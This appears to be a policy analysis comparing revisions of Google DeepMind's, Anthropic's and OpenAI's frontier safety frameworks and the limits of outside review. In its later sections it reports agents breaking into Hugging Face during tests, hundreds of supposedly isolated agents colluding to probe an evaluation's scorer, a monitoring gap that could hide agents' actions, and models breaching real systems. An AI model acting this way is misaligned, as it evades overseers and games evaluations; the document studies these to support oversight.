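The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), doesn't explain the lost number. It says Google DeepMind "sharpened" its thresholds to pick out the most critical threats. That fits the threshold for full automation. In version 2.0, a model crossed it by automating the whole "AI R&D pipeline" at a competitive cost. In version 3.0, the model has to be able to do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google could test this by trying to replace a team, so the revision passes the first half of Lakatos's test, although "any team" might mean one team or every team. "Sharpened" doesn't fit the acceleration threshold, which now rules out less than before. Google DeepMind explained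 its changes better in version 2.0, where a footnote gave its reasons for removing autonomy as a risk category. Version 3.0 lists the past versions without saying what changed.

Matching the clauses also reveals two changes that a search for missing numbers would miss. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind could lower its recommended security if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.0, it can do so simply because other companies' similar public models have weaker security. On the other hand, the company deleted a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

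Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April and was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July. It keeps the phrases "historical rates" and "has been used". It adds "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe, and raises the recommended security for misuse risks to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a comparison by a GovAI staff member, describes the update as a meaningful improvement but criticises Google DeepMind for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm or who can block a release.

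That comparison omits two smaller edits. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind would accept the risk of a model past a threshold "if, for example," it met certain conditions. Version 3.1 removes "for example," which makes the conditions harder to avoid. It also weakens the yearly commitment from updating the framework to reviewing it.

### What a comparison can miss

A developer can change its framework's text without changing what it does. Google DeepMind's councils may still meet, and xAI may still hire outsiders to attack its safeguards. A company can also quietly stop doing something that its framework never required. For each weakened clause, a reader should look for evidence of what the company does, such as test reports published with new models. If the practice continued, the damage is smaller, though the company can now stop without breaking a promise.

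Vaguer wording may also correct false precision, because there is no agreed unit of AI progress. If Google's estimate could be off by 30 percent in either direction, a measurement of 1.8 times could mean anything from about 1.3 to 2.3, so it wouldn't show whether progress had reached the old example figure of 2. That would be a good reason to remove the number, but Google DeepMind hasn't given it. Even then, it would be better to publish the measurement method, fix the baseline years and state the range in which the result counts as undetermined. Similarly, xAI may have lost little protection when it dropped the MASK limit, but it should have replaced the limit with a better one.

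A fixed rubric can miss new kinds of safeguard. If its criteria dealt only with public release, version 3.0 would get no credit for requiring safety cases before large-scale internal use. This requirement may be the version's most valuable addition, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. Raters can update the rubric and score both versions on both the old and new rubrics. If they scored each version only on its own rubric, they couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the framework or the rubric. If the new version does worse on the old rubric and better on the new one, the developer has probably exchanged one kind of protection for another, and someone has to judge whether the exchange was worth it.

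## What the rewrites at Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic put nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the second. Both companies have loosened rules they once presented as firm and have given reasons for many of their changes.

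### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic prints a change log at the end of its policy. The log in version 3.4 covers these versions:

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough below a threshold; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
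| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, more say over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
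| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; changes who sees full risk reports |

Anthropic's log gives a reason for most changes, which makes it more useful than anything Google DeepMind or xAI has published about their revisions. For version 3.0, though, the log only links to an announcement.

Some of the reasons given for early changes had little support. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, the same ability led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said the level of ability it had first chosen did not call for such strong safeguards, but it gave no data.

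In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It reasoned, correctly, that dangerous abilities don't develop in neat levels. But its new promise, to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades safeguards, is easier to keep than a promise to have tests ready. Less than two months after the change, Anthropic launched its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, which is when the tests for ASL-4 would have been due under the old promise.

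### Version 2.2: employees who can reach the weights

ASL-3 security is meant to keep a model's weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and dishonest staff. Until May 2025, the only employees Anthropic explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones, whom a footnote defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access, unless they are state-compromised.

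Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model. It said they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, and that the danger from automated AI research comes mostly from models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

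The weak point in Anthropic's case is its argument about the number of possible thieves, since a single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. Anthropic also couldn't take back published weights, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. It didn't estimate how likely a leak or a jailbreak was.

The capability thresholds stayed the same, so every model would be in the same class under the old text. But under that text, Anthropic might not have met its own standard when it launched Claude Opus 4 a few days later. If it already protected the weights from these employees, the revision had no practical effect. Otherwise, the old policy would have required equally strong interim measures or, failing those, deleting the weights. Anthropic would also have had to pause training of any model at least as capable.

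The revision, which Anthropic calls minor, weakens the framework as written, because it removes a duty and the company supported the change with an argument but no data. The public record doesn't show whether the launch depended on the revision, though an auditor with the security records from May 2025 could probably find out.

### Version 3.0: the promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed this sentence in version 3.0. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

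A footnote in version 2.2 made an exception to the old promise. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency".

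Applying both texts to the same situations shows what changed.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps with weapons and the required safeguards aren't ready | Interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights | Plan to keep up ASL-3 protections, with no stated duty to pause |
| A model could automate AI research and Anthropic is clearly ahead | No training or release until safeguards are adequate | Delay until there is a strong safety argument or the lead is gone |
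| The same model, with a careless competitor close behind | The same, unless Anthropic uses the footnote | No duty to delay |
| The same model, and all such competitors have strong safeguards | No training or release until safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic matches their safeguards |

The remaining duties to delay apply only to models that cross the AI research threshold, so a model that could help design a pandemic pathogen but couldn't transform AI research would not trigger them.

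They also depend on Anthropic having "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or "strong evidence" that all competitors who do are managing the danger well. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know. Under version 2.2, the promise held even if Anthropic didn't know what competitors were doing, but now Anthropic is free to continue if it doesn't know.

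Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The change clearly weakened the policy, but it has had no known effect so far. None of Anthropic's policy texts or announcements names a model that the old promise would have stopped. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it may still pause in other cases, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic could always choose to pause, so these statements don't restore its duty to do so.

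### The AI research threshold

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated AI research. AI R&D-4 was for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was for models that could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", a measure that combines growth in computing power with better algorithms and training methods.

Anthropic put a number on the second. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training run contributed about 3-fold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

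Version 3.0 has only the higher threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Productivity could double without the pace doubling, because researchers also need computing power. In version 3.1, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace. Anthropic says on its website that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance, although in the change log it mentions "some substantive changes" to the definition.

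Under version 3.4, a model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI.

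The alternative criterion, replacing the whole research staff, makes the threshold easier to check because it doesn't require measuring progress across the field. But the new comparison makes the other criterion harder to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that the fastest sustained pace was 50-fold a year. Progress would then have to reach 50 × 50, or 2,500-fold, in a year. Progress of 2,000-fold would have been enough under the old comparison but not under the new one.

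Anthropic also decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of new chips would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but it might only continue at the old rate. The decision fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a very capable model could stay below the threshold until the shortage ended and then suddenly cross it.

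The removal of the AI R&D-4 threshold matters more than these refinements. Under version 2.2, once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make a written case that the risks were acceptable. If it was unsure whether a model had crossed, it had to assume that it had. Now Anthropic acts only when it determines that a model has crossed a threshold, so doubtful cases no longer trigger action.

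Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement of version 3.0 why it removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had judged to be below that threshold two weeks earlier, has the same result under both versions. A more capable model might well have crossed it, but Anthropic no longer has to decide whether a model does, so readers can't tell from the record which models would have.

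Version 3.0 keeps some of the protection elsewhere, in a new category for models with the access and skill to sabotage important work. Anthropic promised to assess this danger in its regular risk reports, but a requirement to describe a risk is weaker than a requirement to make the case that the risk is acceptable.

### Version 3.3: novel weapons and Claude Mythos 5

The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons has had three forms.

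| Version | Who gets the help | How much help | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | A moderately resourced state programme | "Substantially uplift" its abilities | Not stated in the threshold |
| 3.0 | Threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with experts | "Significantly help" | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| 3.3 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from design to release | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

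In version 3.3, Anthropic lowered the amount of harm required to cross the threshold, which brings in more models, but raised the amount of help a model must provide, which leaves some out. A model that greatly speeds up work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but still needs a human specialist for one step, would cross only the older threshold. A model that fully replaces the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross only the newer one.

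Anthropic says it changed the wording because the new version better matches the threat it is worried about. It published a redline but no evidence. The reason is plausible, since a shortage of top specialists may well be what stops most groups, and "replaces a specialist" is easier to test than "significantly helps".

The timing makes the change hard to accept without evidence. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

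That finding nearly matches the amount of help described in version 3.0. Under the older wording, the answer would have depended mainly on whether the model could help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Mythos 5 is therefore the only known model that the revision may have reclassified. Anthropic would have to publish its assessment of the model against the old wording to show whether it did.

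Anthropic had less to gain from finding that its model had not crossed this threshold than it would have a year earlier. Under version 2.2, it expected the threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. Since version 3.0, crossing it means extending ASL-3-strength protections to more uses of the model and sharing policy advice with governments. Anthropic thinks such a model needs much stronger security, but it only recommends this to the industry. Reporting that the model had crossed the threshold would still have been an important public warning.

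Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with the earlier promise to keep assessing models' hacking ability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, notes that Anthropic gave no explanation. Dropping the promise on hacking soon looked like a mistake, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic later found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for hacking ability.

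### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky, whose weapons example helped explain if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, he and Anthropic justify the change partly by arguing that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

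Outsiders can check this claim. If the incentive was distorting Anthropic's judgement, the company should now be more willing to say that its models have crossed thresholds. The Mythos 5 decision doesn't support that, though one case is weak evidence. Anthropic also launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which shows that it could act cautiously under the old rules, at least when it had the safeguards ready.

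Anthropic adds that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't show that the risk is either low or high, and a large laboratory trial it supported didn't settle the question. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that an uncertain result doesn't persuade them.

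That explains well why thresholds failed as a public warning, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the promise to pause, because version 2.2 already had a rule for ambiguous cases.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that a single company can't achieve the strongest safeguards. It could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but says this would have betrayed their purpose. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest of five security levels "currently not possible". The argument is strong for that top level. But for the higher AI research threshold, version 2.2 required at least protection against theft by states, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's fourth level. Anthropic expected that it might need stronger security than this minimum, but the RAND quotation doesn't show that the fourth level is out of reach.

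Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and came to see it more favourably. They think the collective action problem is real, and stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. In their view, the company had three options if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards:

- It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the footnote, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.
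- It could drop the promise openly and offer something else.

They prefer the last, mainly because Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with risk reports that also cover some models used only inside the company. But they worry that competitors will copy the retreat without the new reporting, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They argue that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

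Their list leaves out a less demanding option. Anthropic could have promised to pause if it failed to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause in that case. This promise would have placed little burden on Anthropic and given outsiders one firm commitment to check.

The harshest criticism comes from thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He credits the company for announcing this in advance instead of quietly breaking the rules later. But he thinks a company should still face consequences for making a promise, even if it is right to abandon it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it.

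The commitment was always conditional, but Anthropic didn't claim that the conditions had been met. It changed the policy instead. This wasn't a formal breach, because the policy allowed changes with the board's approval. But version 2.2 put the promise on the first page and the conditions in footnote 17, so the people who feel misled have a reasonable complaint. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let readers believe the commitment was stronger than it was.

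thezvi goes too far when he says that only statements of intent remain. Anthropic still promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, for instance, and outsiders will notice if it doesn't. What has gone is the promise to hold back a dangerous model whatever competitors do, which was the main reason that many people cared about the policy.

He also says that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient. The dates fit this charge. Anthropic revised its security rule days before the rule took effect, dropped AI R&D-4 while struggling to rule it out, and rewrote the novel weapons threshold just before a major assessment. The timing could also be innocent, because staff are most likely to notice a clause's flaws when they're about to apply it.

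The direction of the changes is better evidence. If Anthropic were only correcting flaws, some corrections should make its rules stricter. The first two changes only loosened the rules, while the third loosened them in some ways and tightened them in others. This justifies asking for evidence whenever Anthropic revises a rule that is about to bind it, but doesn't establish its motives.

### OpenAI: from the beta to version 2

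OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. In February 2025, it told governments preparing for the Paris AI summit that it was working on refined thresholds and safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). It released version 2 on 15 April.

| Danger | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only |
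| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to terms of service and monitoring |
| Autonomy | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; other autonomy research only |
| Dangers not yet identified | Standing workstream | No such workstream |

In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, only the tracked dangers, not those on the research list, have thresholds that trigger safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, describes this as downgrading and excluding key risks. He also warns that version 2's change log is incomplete and should not be relied on.

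Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would handle manipulation by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations. These rules limit what customers may do, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI needs better protection.

OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Published in 2026 as a framework for complying with California and EU law, it also covers loss of control and other risks. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI says that the two together describe its practices. Anyone who compares only the versions of the *Preparedness Framework* would wrongly conclude that the company no longer assesses manipulation.

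The lost workstream for identifying unknown risks is harder to replace. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, confirms that the beta included this process. The research list in version 2 is not a substitute, because it covers only risks that have already been named. OpenAI had therefore given up a process that, by SaferAI's scores, the whole industry lacks.

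OpenAI also changed its rule for release. The main change is the loss of a named limit on the risk left after safeguards. The beta set that limit at medium, while the new version requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune reports that OpenAI had previously promised not to release a model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because the beta also allowed the release of a highly capable model if safeguards reduced its risk to medium or below.

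In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity under version 2 of its framework and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Under the beta version, those safeguards would have had to lower the risk two levels, from critical to medium. OpenAI has not said what level of risk remained on the beta's scale, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra would have met that requirement.

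Version 2 also has a clause on competitors. Fortune reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another company had already released a similar one. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that to lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's. These conditions are stricter than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2, which didn't require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than its competitors. Still, OpenAI alone would decide whether it had met the conditions.

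The clearest improvement in version 2 is a separate report on safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group now reviews both the evidence of what a model can do and the evidence that its safeguards work, then assesses the remaining risk.

### The version OpenAI has not published

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The company explained that most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability were the immediate causes, although OpenAI told reporters it was tightening its standards more broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the plan more mildly, as an effort to "evolve" the framework.

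OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by late November. Its 1 September assessment of Astra linked to the April 2025 announcement, and its 18 November post on managing frontier risk describes new processes but not a new framework. Version 2 therefore seems to be still in force, and nobody can yet score the rewrite or compare it clause by clause.

OpenAI says it has adopted new practices, such as wider monitoring and safety cases. These may be larger improvements than anything in version 2. But OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post without revising its framework, and readers can't tell which of these practices it considers binding.

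Version 2 and the November post already differ on who checks OpenAI's decisions. In version 2, OpenAI gives the Safety Advisory Group a standing role in recommending safeguards. In the November post, OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That could be loose phrasing, or it could mean some decisions will no longer go to the group. Readers can only tell which from the published rewrite.

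## What independent reviewers can and cannot verify

Anyone can compare two versions of a framework, but checking whether a company follows it requires access to the company's records, models and staff. Developers have begun to give outside reviewers access, but what the reviewers can verify depends on the task the company assigns them and how much it lets them see.

### Four different jobs

People use "independent review" for at least four kinds of work.

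| Job | Access it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the developer followed its procedure | Dated records of tests, approvals and launches; staff who can explain them | A late test, a skipped approval, a launch without the promised safeguards | A bad test that staff ran on time |
| Repeating a test | The same version of the model without its safeguards, the test materials, enough computing power | Weak elicitation, wrong grades, results that nobody can reproduce | A test that has little to do with the harm |
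| Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion | The full report and the data behind it, including results the developer left out | Overconfidence, missing evidence, a gap in the argument | Mistakes in how the developer collected the data |
| Judging whether the framework is sound | The text, the risk models behind its thresholds, experts on each danger | A threshold that is too high, a danger that the framework leaves out | A good rule that the developer ignores |

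The lapses that Anthropic reported in 2024 included late tests and weak elicitation. A procedural check would have caught the late tests, but someone repeating the tests would have had a better chance of noticing the weak elicitation.

Outside testing is the most established of the four jobs. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Judging a framework requires the least inside access, and raters such as SaferAI already do part of it from public documents. The other two jobs depend most on the company's cooperation.

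### What Anthropic lets reviewers see

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In one, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check only whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic doesn't say whether it will publish the result.

The other kind of review covers Anthropic's risk reports. Reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They also list the key claims they disagree with and recommend ways to reduce the risk further.

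Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) can each decide that a report omits that much.

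This leaves the same gap in biology that Anthropic's duties to delay leave, because a model that is dangerous only for weapons work wouldn't trigger a review. Much of the evidence about such a model would be too dangerous to publish, so the public would need an outside reviewer more than usual.

Anthropic partly closed this gap in April 2026, when it gave the Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of any risk report. It also agreed to get the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects and to brief the Trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, but Anthropic still proposes the candidates. Reviews the Trust requests may also be private.

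Reviewers get nearly the whole report. Anthropic may remove from their copy only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. From the public version, it can also cut trade secrets, personal details and information that could help someone cause harm. Reviewers comment publicly on whether these cuts are reasonable and whether any of them bear on a disagreement. They must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to publish, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

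Anthropic promises reviewers the report and some time for questions, but not the underlying data. These terms are good for judging an argument but less suited to finding evidence that Anthropic has left out. It partly helps that at least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, since some of them will know what is missing, and staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously.

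Anthropic may also split a report among several reviewers. If one reads the evidence that a model behaves well and another reads about the monitoring, they may miss a mistake that undermines both.

The review also comes late, when the models in the report are already in use. Anthropic's executives approve the report first, reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

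### Two reviews inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research began testing deeper access at OpenAI on 21 July 2026, the day after the company discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The two spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

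The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's replay of the July attack could have revealed that one only if the recorded agents had happened to exploit it. OpenAI accepted the findings and says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards.

METR and Redwood haven't verified those fixes. They also assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings are limited evidence about OpenAI's current system.

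OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed, although they could in some earlier evaluations, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

In the other review, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

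METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

The three investigators had six days on site, or 18 working days between them. Reading alone would take one person about 73 eight-hour days for 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

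Anyone with the logs can check the numbers by counting the messages again, but working out why an agent did something requires judgement, and the AI assistants were weakest at that. The conclusion about motive is therefore probably less reliable than the numbers. It is still more credible than if OpenAI alone had reached it, because the company had an obvious interest in a harmless explanation.

### The assessments announced in November

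In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

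| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Access only for agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
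| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of this work is testing or judging evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. The announced projects also don't assess whether the *Preparedness Framework* is sound.

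Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most ambitious project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

The question about internal use is especially hard to answer with a "no", for the same reason that failed tests can't rule out an ability. If Apollo's researchers read 3,000 randomly chosen records out of a million and found nothing, the 95 percent upper bound would still be about 1,000 attempts across the million records.

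Even this calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attempt they read and draw the sample themselves from a complete list. If OpenAI picked the records, finding no attempts in them would not set such a limit for the rest. METR's terms help here because it can set its own priorities and choose its own searches within the training run it examines.

### How far this is from employee access

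OpenAI has given the assessors less access than its employees have, as Transluce acknowledges about its own agreement. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning, past test transcripts and safety case documents over six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four reviewers seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell reviewers what the reviewers have missed.

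Apollo can suggest staff to interview, but OpenAI must approve them. If any other OpenAI employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who wants to raise a problem without OpenAI knowing would have to go to someone other than Apollo.

OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't disclose what the engineer said. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was serious.

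OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it could make the company look bad. Apollo's agreement applies the same principle to redactions. The promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because a damaging document will often contain confidential details too.

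If Transluce has a dispute with OpenAI, it first raises it with its contact there, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can also take its concerns directly to the committee, which will receive its full findings. The committee outranks the managers involved, but it is still part of the organisation under review.

Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Both Transluce and Apollo can explain how redactions limited their work. This improves on the summer's trial because readers will at least know where the evidence has gaps.

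The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, since one of them took part in the July attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed badly on such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. So a reassuring public report from Transluce will provide no direct evidence about OpenAI's internal-only models.

### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

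Critics doubt that reviewers can be independent on such terms. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different conditions for each assessor. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check the magazine's account carefully, but Transluce and Apollo themselves describe many of the same restrictions.

Payment is the most familiar problem. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be paid fairly, and Apollo generally asks for market rates. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in them.

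Apollo's rules deal with direct bribery, but not with a reviewer's hope of being hired again. Transluce works for free but still has some of the same incentive, because it expects to do a second, broader assessment in early 2027 and needs OpenAI's agreement. Unpaid reviewers also need funding, and donations may not support enough of them to cover every large developer. A regulator or pooled fund that paid reviewers and assigned them to companies would address both problems better than a ban on fees.

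Anthropic tries to exclude conflicts of interest through its selection rules. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also says reviewers shouldn't depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. The word "entirely" makes this example of a conflict weak, because it wouldn't cover an organisation that earned 90 percent of its income from AI developers.

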